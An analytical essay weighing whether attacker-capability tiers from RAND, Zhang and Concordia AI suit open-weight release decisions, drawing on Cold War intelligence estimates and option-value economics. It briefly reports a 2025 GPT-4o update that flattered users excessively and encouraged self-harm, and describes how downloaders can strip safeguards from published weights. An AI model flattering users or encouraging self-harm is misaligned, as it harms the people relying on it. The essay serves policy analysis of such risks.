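# Whether capability-only attacker tiers fit decisions to release AI model weights

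## Open weights and the rule of planning against capabilities

A company that has finished training an AI model has to decide who may use it and on what terms. The model's weights are a very large set of numbers produced by training. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on release policy, the weights capture what the model has learned, and anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it. In an open-weight release, the company publishes the weights for anyone to download. With a closed model, the company keeps the weights and lets people use the model only through its own service, where it can monitor them and refuse requests. There are also many options between these two.

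The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a range of ways to release a model. At one end, users get only an app. With more access, they can connect their own software to the model through an interface, or use that interface to fine-tune it, which means training it a little more for their own purpose. Releases are more open when users can download the weights, and fully open source when the developer also publishes the training code and data. Most "open" models include only the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds access for approved researchers only, and staged release, where the developer widens access step by step and monitors how people use the model. The most important distinction is whether people can download the weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) explains that if they can't,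 the developer can still update its safety filters, cut off a user or shut the model down. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can do none of these things and cannot get the weights back.

Open-weight models are now capable enough to make the decision to release weights a hard one. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models trailed the best closed models by only four to seven months in cyber capability. Developers disagree about what to do. Thinking Machines Lab, which had just published the weights of two models, recommends in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) taking the most open option that the evidence supports at each step. In *Our position on open-weights models* (2026), Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic, which keeps its own models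 closed, had never asked for a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. The remaining question is whether to release the weights of models that do have dangerous capabilities.

Judging those requires imagining an attacker, who is usually described by skill, money and organisation but not by motive. Zhang's scheme for profiling attackers, for example, covers the capacities that would help someone do harm with AI, but not what the attacker wants. Military planners have long done the same under the capabilities doctrine, which holds that they should prepare for what an adversary can do, whatever they think it intends.

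### Can and will

Abbot Smith's *Notes on 'Capabilities' in National Intelligence*, a secret 1956 essay that the CIA has since declassified, explains the doctrine well. Smith worked on the agency's national estimates, which were papers on what presidents and cabinet members should expect from other countries. The young CIA had borrowed much of its method from the armed forces, and Smith wanted to see how well this part of it suited the agency's work.

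In military usage, an enemy capability is a course of action that the enemy is physically able to take and that would affect our own commander's mission. Intelligence officers work out these capabilities from factors such as weather, terrain, distance, and the strength and position of enemy forces. For the CIA's purposes, Smith replaced the commander's mission with the security interests of the United States, which he admitted are much harder to define.

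He carefully distinguished estimating what a country can do from predicting what it will do. Prediction requires knowledge, experience and, on his account, divination and luck. Estimating capabilities also takes judgment, but an analyst can count divisions and measure roads, and can teach the job to someone else.

The doctrine grew out of the failure of an earlier method. Harold Kehm describes this history in *Notes on Some Aspects of Intelligence Estimates*, a reply to Smith and to a Colonel Kirtland who had attacked the doctrine. Kehm recalls that officers once had to estimate the enemy's mission and deduce his moves from it, but after the First World War the US Army decided that this required too much clairvoyance. An instructor at its staff college used to illustrate the problem with the German general von Kluck, who changed his mind four times in one day and issued three different orders.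 Even a perfect reading of his intentions that morning would have been out of date by midday, while the number of troops he had to carry them out would hardly have changed.

In its strict form, the doctrine forbids the intelligence officer to omit a capability because it seems unlikely. One reason is that the commander bears the responsibility and should choose which risks to run. The other is that the doctrine's teachers could point to disasters that had followed even careful omissions. Some of them held that the commander himself must prepare for every capability on the list as if the enemy were sure to attempt it. Smith found this "somewhat academic" and doubted that any good commander had ever done it. Kehm points out that under the Army's own field manual, the intelligence officer was to say which capabilities were more probable whenever he had evidence.

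Kehm also distinguishes capabilities planning from worst-case planning, a difference that people who invoke the doctrine tend to miss. He quotes an officer who taught his men to pick whatever course worked best against the enemy's most dangerous capability. Kehm considered this a relapse into the old method, because the officer had assumed that the enemy would choose that capability, which is an assumption about intent. A developer who assumes that the most skilled person who might download a model will attack has likewise made an unstated guess about motive.

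A bare list of capabilities also leaves out opposition. Smith quotes an estimate that the Chinese Communists could commit and support about 150,000 troops in Indochina, which leaves out whether anyone could stop them. He calls this a gross capability. A net capability is what an actor can do against the opposition it would meet, as in the judgment that Israel's army of 49,000 could defeat any of its immediate neighbours. Gross capabilities can rise while net capabilities stay the same, as would happen if the United States and the Soviet Union both grew stronger in the same proportion.

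Smith thought policymakers needed the net figure, but they seldom got it where American forces were involved, because intelligence officers did not know US war plans and the military disliked their guessing. As a result, no national estimate gave the likely outcome of a Soviet invasion of western Europe against the opposing armies.

Kehm disliked the new terms "gross" and "net" capability. He argued that the Soviets could do almost anything if unopposed, so a truly gross capability is limitless and therefore uninformative. A net capability exists only under stated conditions, and there are as many net capabilities as there are situations. He is right, but this seems to make Smith's distinction more useful. The claim that a published model would let a small gang break into hospital networks is a gross claim until somebody specifies what defences the hospitals have and whether their defenders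 have the same model.

### Striking Iceland off the list

A large country can do more things than any estimate could cover, so Smith, unlike the military, allowed estimators to leave out capabilities that were trivial or improbable. They could judge an action improbable if it would serve none of the country's objectives or work against them, if it would go against the political, moral or psychological compulsions on the country's rulers, or if its consequences would be too bad to make it worthwhile.

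His example of the first is that Britain could certainly conquer Iceland, and this would affect American security, but it would serve no British objective he knew of, "at least in time of peace". The qualification was needed, since British troops had occupied Iceland in May 1940. His example of the second is an American preventive war against the Soviet Union, which he thought morally and politically unthinkable under any likely government. The third ground excluded very little, because most disastrous actions had already failed one of the other tests, and the few that remained were so grave that estimators kept them in anyway. For example, every estimate on the Soviet Union covered its capabilities for general war with the United States, even though such a war seemed improbable.

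Smith had limited trust in these tests because, he warned, objectives can change with or without a change of government, and countries can pursue several conflicting ones at once. He wanted estimators to be very certain that an objective was genuine, deeply felt and almost sure to govern what the country did before they discarded a capability that conflicted with it. Few people had expected Tito to turn against Stalin, or the United States to give up isolationism. Smith advised estimators to reject many capabilities as improbable, but not to rule any out completely.

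All of the tests require a specific actor. Outsiders can ask what Britain would want with Iceland because they can study Britain's government, history and foreign policy.

### Bombers and missiles

American estimates of Soviet forces give some idea of how this kind of planning works. Raymond Garthoff reviewed the record in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, written for a conference on the CIA's Cold War analysis. He found that estimators leaned towards the worst case they considered plausible. They thought this prudent because an underestimate could lead to defeat, while an overestimate would only mean more defence than necessary.

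Between 1955 and 1957, US intelligence projected a Soviet force of 700 to 800 heavy bombers, and there was a public outcry over a "bomber gap". The Soviet Union never fielded more than 150, plus about 50 configured as tankers to refuel other aircraft. U-2 spy planes photographed the aircraft factories, and by 1958 CIA analysts had dispelled the fear of a gap.

A "missile gap" took its place. In December 1957, two months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, estimators forecast up to 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles by mid-1961. The Soviets had four in 1961. Their leaders had decided to wait for a better missile before deploying in quantity. Air Force intelligence still expected up to 950 by mid-1964, but the Soviets had 209 that year. Robert McNamara became defense secretary in January 1961, after an election campaign in which the gap had been a major issue, and made it his first priority.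 In the WGBH interview *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, he recalled that it took him three or four weeks to discover that the gap favored the United States, which had roughly 6,000 strategic warheads to the Soviets' 300.

Those are the famous misses. Garthoff's account includes others, some of them in the opposite direction:

| Soviet force | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy bombers | 700–800 (forecasts of 1955–57) | At most 150, plus about 50 configured as tankers |
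| Tanker aircraft | 850 by 1959 (forecast of 1954) | About 70 at most |
| Intercontinental missiles | Up to 500 by mid-1961 (forecast of 1957) | 4 in 1961 |
| Medium bombers | About 700 by 1958 (forecasts of 1954–57) | More than twice as many by 1960 |
| Medium- and intermediate-range missile launchers | 250 by mid-1961, then level (forecasts of 1960) | 709 at the peak in 1964 |

Much of the error in this table concerns what Soviet leaders would choose to build, and much less concerns what they could build, so the first three rows are not clear evidence that the capabilities doctrine failed. Smith (1969), in *On The Accuracy Of National Intelligence Estimates*, thought the missile-gap forecast had probably rested on expert opinion about how many missiles the Soviets could manufacture after one successful test. Even if the experts had been exactly right about the factories, the forecast would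 have been wrong, because Moscow decided not to use them that way. The finished estimate had turned a judgment about what the Soviets could build into a prediction of what they would have. The case is not entirely clear, since Garthoff also lists real doubts about Soviet production capacity and test results.

The bomber case is similar. Analysts had too little information about Soviet aviation, but they also had a mistaken idea of what Soviet planners thought they needed. American strategists cared about striking across oceans and assumed that their opponents did too. Soviet leaders cared at least as much about the American bases and NATO forces nearby. The American assumption made the long-range forecasts too high and the medium-range ones too low. As late as 1963, estimators admitted "difficulty understanding the Soviet rationale" for so many shorter-range weapons and suggested that Soviet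 strategic thinking was lagging.

US intelligence also made errors about capability in the plain sense. The CIA estimated in an August 1950 memorandum that the Soviet Union had 25 atomic bombs, when it had no stockpile of ready weapons. Estimates of Soviet military manpower stayed between 4 and 4.5 million through the early and middle 1950s, while the true number rose to nearly 6 million and fell back. Garthoff judged that such mistakes had no important influence on policy. The consequential errors were the two gaps, which depended heavily on supposed Soviet plans.

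Estimators did no better when they addressed intent directly, and they both overestimated and underestimated the threat. In December 1950 they warned that Moscow might already have decided on general war. In September 1962 they left the impression that the Soviets would probably not put missiles in Cuba. Smith later reconstructed their reasoning, which was that such a move would be out of keeping with past Soviet conduct and would probably end in disaster for the Soviets. That mistaken reasoning is very close to his own second and third grounds for exclusion. He also accepted as fair a senator's complaint that later estimates of how many intercontinental missiles the Soviets intended to have were far too low. Objectives can also change for the better. In December 1988 an estimate found no convincing evidence of basic change in the Soviet approach to nuclear war, and within a week Mikhail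 Gorbachev had announced that he would cut his forces by 500,000 men.

Probably the best argument for planning against capabilities is that forces are easier to observe than intentions. Richard Betts, a political scientist who commented on Garthoff's paper, preferred capability estimates for this reason. Douglas MacEachin, a former head of analysis at the CIA, thought Soviet intentions were impossible to know and that trying to assess them was a trap. But hardly anyone avoids assessing intentions. Anyone who forecasts next year's forces is also guessing at this year's decisions, whether or not they write the guess down. For *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Keren Yarhi-Milo (2013) went through more than 30,000 documents on how American and British officials had read the Soviet Union and Nazi Germany. Her findings fit a pattern in which intelligence organisations focus on counting weapons and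 then infer the adversary's intentions from the count.

### What the insurance costs

Garthoff also objects to the idea that overestimates serve as insurance. Insurance does not normally increase the risk it covers, but American estimates could help to shape the threat they were supposed to measure, because they influenced American policy and forces, and Soviet leaders reacted to those. Estimators almost never allowed for this and treated Soviet intentions and programmes as fixed. Garthoff does not quantify the effect, and he concedes that the influence of the estimates on US defence programmes is hard to judge, so it would be a mistake to blame the arms race on them. Still, an overestimate could increase the Soviet threat as well as waste money.

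McNamara still defended conservative planning after the missile gap had turned out not to exist. In his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech*, given in San Francisco in September 1967, he said that security depends on "assuming a worst plausible case" about both an aggressor's capabilities and his intentions. He did not believe that the Soviet Union was trying to acquire the means to destroy America's nuclear forces in a first strike. But he called the question in a sense irrelevant, because the United States would keep enough weapons to retaliate whatever Moscow intended. His argument is hard to fault for that particular problem, because wasting money on too many submarines is much less serious than risking the country by buying too few.

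Planning against capabilities does not mean the cautious choice is always right. Kirtland had complained that the doctrine makes every decision conservative, and Kehm largely agreed, adding that leaders usually ought to be conservative in matters of life and death. But he insisted that the doctrine calls for the course that accomplishes the mission most effectively in the face of everything the enemy can do, which may not be the course most certain to succeed. The safest plan can also lead to the most casualties. Planners still have to weigh losses against gains, and a list of enemy capabilities covers only part of what they need to consider.

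### Which conditions carry over to weight release

McNamara's argument depends on several features of his situation, most obviously that he knew who the adversary was. The United States could photograph Soviet factories, and it had reason to treat Soviet leaders as hostile even when it doubted that they wanted war. A developer about to publish weights doesn't know who its adversaries will be, because anyone can download the file.

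In 2001 the Pentagon's defence review adopted "capabilities-based" planning on the ground that the United States could not know which country or group would threaten it decades later. Planners would study how an enemy might fight and worry less about who it was. This version of the doctrine is much closer to the developer's problem than anything in Smith, but it has drawn fierce criticism. An essay in USNI News likened the resulting enemy to a fog bank, with no geography, objectives or preferred way of fighting, and argued that planners cannot tell which weapons are worth having without knowing those things. For example, a short-range stealth fighter looks excellent for central Europe in 1990, where there were airfields everywhere, but range and payload matter far more than stealth over the Pacific. The essay overreaches when it also blames the planning method for American failures to deter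 everyone from al-Qaeda to Russia, but the fighter example is good. If a developer has no particular adversary in mind, the list of capabilities grows to include whatever anybody might do with the model, and Smith's tests cannot shorten it because there is nobody whose objectives the developer could examine.

The doctrine also works best when the defender can see the capabilities in question. A developer can test its own model before release, though Zhang quotes the machine-learning researcher David Krueger as saying that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. But the developer knows almost nothing about the people who would use the model.

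The rule also depends on the planner bearing the losses from an overestimate, and this condition fails fairly clearly for open weights. Leaving aside Garthoff's point about Soviet reactions, an overestimate cost Washington money that it spent on its own forces. A developer that withholds weights gives up something itself, but it also deprives businesses, researchers and others of a model they would have put to ordinary use. Some of these people are defenders. Thinking Machines Lab notes that the abilities that would help an attacker exploit software flaws could help a defender find and patch them first. If so, withholding the model weakens part of the defence it is meant to protect, and "over-insurance" is the wrong name for the mistake.

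The lopsided loss is the condition that holds up best, at least for a model that really could help someone cause a catastrophe. Estimators could revise their bomber forecasts every year, and did, but nobody can recall weights that others have downloaded. A developer that has been too cautious can still publish later, as Thinking Machines Lab observes of models held back today, although by then another company may have released something just as capable.

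## What attacker capability tiers measure

Much of the later work on who might attack AI companies builds on five tiers from RAND (2024), an American research organisation. Sella Nevo and five colleagues wrote RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* to help companies stop people from stealing the weights of their most capable models. In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo explained that people tended to ask whether a system was secure or insecure, although nothing is ever perfectly secure. His team wanted to work out what it would take to stop a particular kind of attacker, so they sorted hacking operations into five "operational capacity" categories:

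| Tier | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateur attempts | One, with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access |
| 2. Professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable in security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access |
| 3. Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure but no access (insiders have access but far fewer resources) |
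| 4. Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and the resources of a state |
| 5. Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades |

The figures define each tier, and the names are only examples. The tiers form a single cumulative scale, so by definition an operation in any tier can do everything that operations in lower tiers can. To build this scale, RAND had to combine money, expertise, staff, infrastructure and prior access into one number. It acknowledges that this is a simplification and that the tiers mark points on a continuum.

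The scale ranks operations, so the same people can appear in different tiers. An experienced hacker's attack counts as an amateur attempt if it is sent unchanged to thousands of websites. A capable gang's operation belongs in the second tier if the gang isn't trying very hard. The strongest states run fourth-tier operations more than 100 times a year and reserve fifth-tier operations for a handful of targets. Nevo compared these two tiers to a country's army and its special forces.

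The tiers therefore partly reflect motive. The difference between a state's routine operation and its top-priority one is partly how badly the government wants the target. A state that could spend a billion dollars on stealing a model, but doesn't care about the model, will never mount a fifth-tier operation against it. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that attackers in the lower tiers usually want money or do it "for the lols", and that states want things like commercial secrets or the ability to take out an electrical grid. However, the definitions classify an operation only by the effort behind it, not the reason for it.

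The third tier oddly groups ten professional criminals with a single disgruntled researcher, because RAND judges that defending against either costs a company about the same. That makes sense for planning a security budget, but it shows that the scale partly measures the cost of defense. The researcher is dangerous because of access to the weights, which would be no advantage if anyone could download them.

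### What the scores assume

RAND then listed 38 ways to get access to a company's weights and, after interviewing 32 experts, scored how likely each tier was to succeed with each of them. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, and a score of 5 means more than 80%. For example, tricking employees scores 3 for amateurs and 5 for crime syndicates. An armed break-in scores 1 for the three lowest tiers, 2 for a state's routine operations and 4 for its top-priority ones. These scores are rough averages of expert opinion, and the experts agreed much more about the lower tiers than about states.

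Box 5.1 of the report defines what the experts estimated. Each score applies to one operation against an average technology company with ordinary commercial security. The operation counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if more steps remain. Three conditions must all hold: the target has the weakness, the attacker can exploit it, and the attacker is willing to do so, given the costs and risks, "when necessary to steal model weights".

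The scores therefore include willingness, but only in a narrow sense. Given the box's assumption that a gang wants the weights, the experts had to judge whether it would go as far as bribing an employee or breaking in with guns. A low score for armed break-ins may reflect reluctance as much as inability, and readers can't tell the two apart from the number.

This assumption is reasonable for a company guarding its weights. The company doesn't need to know what proportion of criminals want to steal them, as long as it is confident that some do. Nevo estimates that a frontier model's weights are worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more, which is a good reason to be confident.

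RAND also warns in the box that if many operations from one tier are likely, the chance that at least one succeeds is higher than the score. For example, if each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of twenty succeeds is 88%. To calculate this chance, a company needs to know how many attempts to expect, which depends on how many people want to try. RAND does not estimate that.

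RAND's procedure does not fully take the warning into account. RAND built five security levels to match the five tiers, and generally put a protection into the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for the relevant attack method. An attack method that gave amateurs a 15% chance per attempt would therefore not, on its own, put a protection into the lowest of the five levels, even if thousands of amateurs were trying. RAND adjusted the levels after further discussion with its experts, so this may not matter much in practice.

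The descriptions of whom the scores represent are also slightly inconsistent. A note under the table of scores refers to "a single arbitrary actor" from the tier, but according to the box, the scores represent whichever actor in the tier is most capable of that attack. Those could be very different actors in a tier that contains both hacking gangs and disgruntled employees. If the box is right, the scores overstate what a typical member could do. A company can still use them to choose its defenses, but it would be a mistake to apply them to a whole population of possible users.

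### A scale for guarding weights

A company uses the security levels by deciding which tier of attacker it wants to keep out and then looking up the matching protections. RAND limited this framework to the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, and excluded models whose weights nobody needs to secure. It said briefly that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public, and that the decision to publish should depend on whether the model's risks justify controlling access to it.

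On this view, a developer first decides whether a model is too dangerous to release. It needs to ask how capable an attacker to prepare for, which is the question the tiers address, only if it decides to keep the model private. RAND did not offer the tiers as a way to decide on release, so it would be unfair to criticise them for doing that badly.

A follow-up paper, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), applied the same five tiers to the research secrets behind AI models, such as new training methods. It took no position on which secrets a company should share. According to the paper, that decision has to account for how much harm a secret could enable, how likely other people are to discover it independently, and what competitors are doing. The tiers don't measure any of these factors.

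Nevo also distinguished theft from publication when Rodriguez and Harris asked about two well-known leaks. Somebody leaked Meta's Llama model in 2023, but Meta had been giving it to almost anyone who asked and planned to publish it anyway. In 2024 an employee of a Mistral customer uploaded Mistral's Miqu model, and Mistral's chief executive joked that the uploader might consider attribution. Nevo found both cases interesting but did not think his report was about such events.

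### How tiers entered release thinking

The tiers reached release decisions mostly through published safety policies, in which many AI developers commit to stronger safeguards as their models become more capable. RAND noticed in 2024 that these policies often defined their levels by which attackers a model should be secured against, and offered its own security levels as a rough blueprint. Developers also describe attackers in these policies to specify what kind of person a model must not be able to help.

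Zhang collected these descriptions from the policies of twelve frontier developers, as they stood on 21 April 2026. The survey covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For cyberattacks, Amazon describes "a moderately skilled actor", such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking. OpenAI's "novice" is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Anthropic, in its section on novel weapons, refers to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Magic, a smaller developer, gives an unusually precise description of a talented and malicious computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million worth of computing. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia do not describe an attacker.

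Nearly all of these descriptions are about skill and resources. A few words refer to motive: Magic's undergraduate is malicious, OpenAI mentions terrorists, and the Emirati company G42 considers "even a determined actor". But these words only establish that the imagined person is hostile. None of the descriptions Zhang quotes includes an estimate of how many such people there are.

Zhang instead objects that terms like "well-resourced" are too vague to test a model against, and proposes a profile with six attributes: technical skill with AI, prior knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Infrastructure has four tiers and the others have five, which allows 12,500 different profiles. Zhang drew on RAND's categories, but the profile separates what RAND combined into a single scale.

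One of Zhang's example attackers is a graduate microbiologist who works alone, has less than $1,000 and access to a university laboratory, and has been planning for months. Another is a group of five criminals with up to $1 million and their own tools, who are comfortable with AI but want a payoff within days. A quick assessment might label both "moderately capable", but they would want different help from a model. The microbiologist already has the knowledge and would mainly want help with planning, while the criminals would want the model to fill gaps in what they know about their targets. A developer would therefore have to run different tests to find out whether its model helped each of them.

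Zhang gives motives in these examples, describing the microbiologist as ideologically committed and the criminals as wanting money. But motive is not one of the six attributes, so Zhang leaves it out when converting the descriptions into tiers. Without it, the microbiologist is a well-trained person with a laboratory, little money and a project lasting several months, a description that also fits many harmless graduate students. Only the time attribute excludes those students, because it is defined as how long someone pursues "a harmful objective". Zhang's scheme therefore assumes intent, much as RAND's box does.

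The evidence behind the tiers also comes only from attackers. Zhang based the money tiers largely on a study of forty jihadist plots in western Europe, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000 in today's money, and based the time tiers partly on American terrorism cases. Records like these are a sensible way to find out what means attackers have tended to have. They can't show what share of people with those means go on to attack anyone, because they leave out everyone who didn't.

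Zhang leaves staged release and acceptable levels of risk to future work, so this isn't a release rule either. But Zhang argues that developers of open-weight models need such profiles most urgently, because they cannot undo a release. Zhang also points out that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have largely not published any.

Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and the developer Z.AI took the further step in 2026. Their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* uses types of actor to help set the thresholds at which a model becomes too dangerous to publish. There are four types:

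- Ordinary users leave the weights alone and rely on tools and workarounds that other people have published.
- Skilled developers can modify a model on a single machine with publicly available tools.
- Professional teams have the engineering capacity to retrain a model fully and build larger systems around it.
- Well-resourced actors have expertise, data, money and computing power comparable to a developer's own team.

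Concordia AI and Z.AI reason that an open release gives all four types of attacker access to the model at once. They conclude that the capability thresholds for open-weight models may need to be lower than for closed ones. The attacker types are one part of an overall judgment that also covers where people will use the model, what it can do and how well society could absorb the harm. That judgment feeds into their release zones.

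The four types classify people by what they could do to a model, not by what they would want to do with it. "All four types at once" is also a slight exaggeration for the largest models, since an ordinary user may have the file but no machine that can run it. Elsewhere in the same document, Concordia AI and Z.AI accept that running and modifying these models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors.

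Most importantly, they observe that the types interact. An ordinary user doesn't have to know how to remove a model's safeguards, because a professional team can remove them and publish the modified model for anyone to download. RAND's scale includes no such interaction. An intelligence agency's break-in doesn't help an amateur burgle the same building unless the agency leaves a way in.

### From theft to release

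People use attacker capability tiers for three different purposes. Security teams use them to decide how well to guard weights against theft, testers use them to decide which attackers an evaluation should imitate, and developers may use them to decide whether to publish the weights.

In an evaluation, the tier determines how much skill, time and money the testers should allow. Zhang cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that models succeeded more often at hacking tasks when they had a larger computing budget, so a test with a small budget will underestimate an attacker with a large one. The testers supply the intent by setting the task. In one trial that Zhang describes, novices with access to several frontier models answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as novices who had only internet search. The researchers had asked both groups to try, so the trial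 is evidence about what novices could do if they wanted to, but it doesn't measure how many want to.

A release decision needs both, but the assumption from reasoning about theft that the attacker is hostile clearly doesn't apply to it. Everyone on RAND's scale has set out to take something that a company is trying to protect. Even this shows only that they want the weights, and an industrial spy may well want a product to sell and have no interest in a catastrophe. Downloading a published model doesn't show any hostility. A student, a hospital's IT department and a criminal all download it in the same way, and most people who download one do so as an ordinary part of their work.

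The ranking by difficulty doesn't apply to published weights either. The budgets in RAND's table pay for getting past a company's defences, and publication removes those defences. An amateur with $1,000 then has the same file as an intelligence agency. The relevant difference between them is what they can do with it, and skill at breaking into computers is a poor guide to that. An expert microbiologist who knows nothing about hacking would be at or near the bottom of RAND's scale. In its safety policy, Google DeepMind similarly judges that the people who would gain the most help with weapons are unlikely to be able to steal weights at the level of RAND's third tier. Zhang's attributes work better here because they treat knowledge of the harmful field separately.

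A cumulative scale is also much less useful for deciding whether to release weights than for securing them. Defences that can stop a state's routine operations will generally stop gangs and amateurs too, so a security team can plan for one tier. It can also choose a different tier for each thing it protects. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that guards its weights at the fourth level and its research secrets at the second. A developer that publishes weights can't choose a tier in this way, because it can't give amateurs access while excluding syndicates. Asking which is the highest tier that could misuse the model doesn't help either. A thousand experts with a billion dollars could probably do serious harm with almost any capable model, so a rule against releasing anything they could misuse would come close to banning all releases.

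Two parts of the reasoning still hold. The first is the focus on the most capable actor. If one professional team removes a model's safeguards and publishes the result, everyone else benefits from its skill, so developers are right to test what a model could do after an expert has modified it. Some intent is still necessary, because a team has to want to publish the modified version, but one team is enough, and some people would do it out of curiosity or annoyance at a model that refuses too much.

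RAND's warning about repeated attempts matters more for a published model because many more people can try. It is also harder to act on for a published model, because the developer cannot see what people do with downloaded weights, whereas a company can monitor its own network and get some idea of how often people attack it.

Nevo's reasoning about employees may be a better starting point for thinking about release. Employees with permission to read the weights don't need to break in, so what matters most is whether they would take them. He asked Rodriguez and Harris to imagine a chief executive who is 98% confident in each of fifty such people, which he thought was already unrealistically high when somebody might bribe them, extort them or appeal to their ideology. The chance that all fifty prove trustworthy is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the chance of a leak is almost two-thirds. This calculation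 depends on the number of people and a guess about what they might be led to do, and hardly on their skill.

People who download open weights resemble employees in that they already have access. An employer can choose, vet and monitor its staff, but a developer can't do this with anonymous users. An employee with full access could leak the weights with little skill, whereas a user who wanted to cause a disaster would also have to be capable of it, so a developer would still need something like Zhang's profiles. But the estimated risk would depend heavily on the guess about intent. If the chief executive could be 99.9% confident in each of the fifty employees, the chance of a leak would fall from 64% to about 5%, even though the employees' capabilities hadn't changed.

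## Irreversible release and the value of waiting

A developer with no good guess about what its users want may still have a good reason to hold a model back. The argument from irreversibility runs roughly as follows:

1. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot recall them, monitor their use or reliably repair them.
2. A model may have dangers that nobody discovers until after its release.
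3. A developer that withholds a model can still publish it later.
4. So a developer that is unsure whether a model is dangerous should wait.

Two OpenAI releases from 2025 show how much it matters whether a developer can recall a model. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) draws this comparison and puts gpt-oss-120b's downloads at over 3 million a month. Fixes to open-weight models are also unreliable because they reach only the users who choose to install them, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out.

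The GPT-4o case is also an example of late discovery. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers announced in 2025 either that early warning alerts had already gone off for their new models or that they could not rule out further tests showing the models had crossed a danger threshold. They added safeguards as a precaution, but this is much less useful for published weights because users can remove the safeguards.

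Calling a release "irreversible" is a slight exaggeration. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* notes that a developer can slow a model's spread by halting downloads, and can make it obsolete sooner by offering a safer replacement. These measures would help against harms that grow with the number of users, but would do little about a catastrophe that requires only one copy.

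### Option value

The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises alone, because waiting has downsides too. Economists worked out how to weigh these against the benefits of waiting in the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area when its future value is uncertain. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, asked whether to build a ring road around Paris through public forests. Planners usually replaced uncertain future benefits with their average, and Henry proved that this leads them to take irreversible decisions too often. It ignores the fact that a planner who waits may learn something and choose differently, which is impossible once the forest has been cut down.

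The value of keeping that choice is called option value, or quasi-option value. In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) models it with two periods, where the uncertainty is resolved at the start of the second. A planner who waits can pick whichever course turns out better, which has an expected value of E[max(develop, preserve)]. A planner who must decide today can only pick the course with the higher expected value, which gives max(E[develop], E[preserve]). Option value is the first value minus the second, and it is never negative. It does not depend on disliking risk, so even a planner who cares only about averages should count it.

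An invented example shows how this applies to weights. Suppose that a published model would bring 10 units of benefit a year for two years, but has a 10% chance of being dangerous, in which case publishing it at any time would cause a loss of 150. Releasing it now is worth 20 − 15 = 5 on average, so a developer that considered only this average would release it. But if a year of testing would show for certain whether the model is dangerous, the developer could give up the first year's benefit and publish only if the model is safe. This has a 90% chance of gaining 10, so waiting is worth 9 on average.

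The option value here is also 9. Without the test results, publishing in the second year would be worth 10 − 15 = −5, so the developer would keep the model closed and get nothing.

Releasing now is worth 20 minus a tenth of the loss, so waiting is better only if the loss exceeds 110. With a loss of 100, releasing now is worth 10, which is better than waiting even though the option value is still 9. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, insist that option value always favours waiting but may not be large enough to justify it, a distinction they thought another economist had missed. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives a similar rule for companies, which should invest only when deferring costs more than the expected value of the information they would gain.

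If the developer learns nothing during the year, however, waiting is worth 0 and releasing now is still worth 5. If the tests never flag a safe model as dangerous but miss some dangerous ones, which the developer then publishes, waiting is better than releasing now only if the tests catch more than about 71% of dangerous models. That rate would be hard to reach if Krueger is right that current tests can show danger but not safety.

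Option value may also matter less than the basic estimates. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, describes a study of Costa Rican forests. In that study, option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. The same could easily be true of model weights. If the chance of danger in the example were 1%, releasing now would be worth 18.5 and waiting only 9.9.

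### Where intent enters the calculation

The example does not involve attackers or their motives, and its sums would be the same if the danger were an accident. Some dangers of open weights are accidental. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that users can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards by retraining it on harmless data, and that a flaw in one popular model can spread to many products built on it. Irreversibility is a reason for caution about any uncertain harm, whether accidental or deliberate. It therefore supports part of the conservative position on open weights, but it does not support ranking attackers by capability alone.

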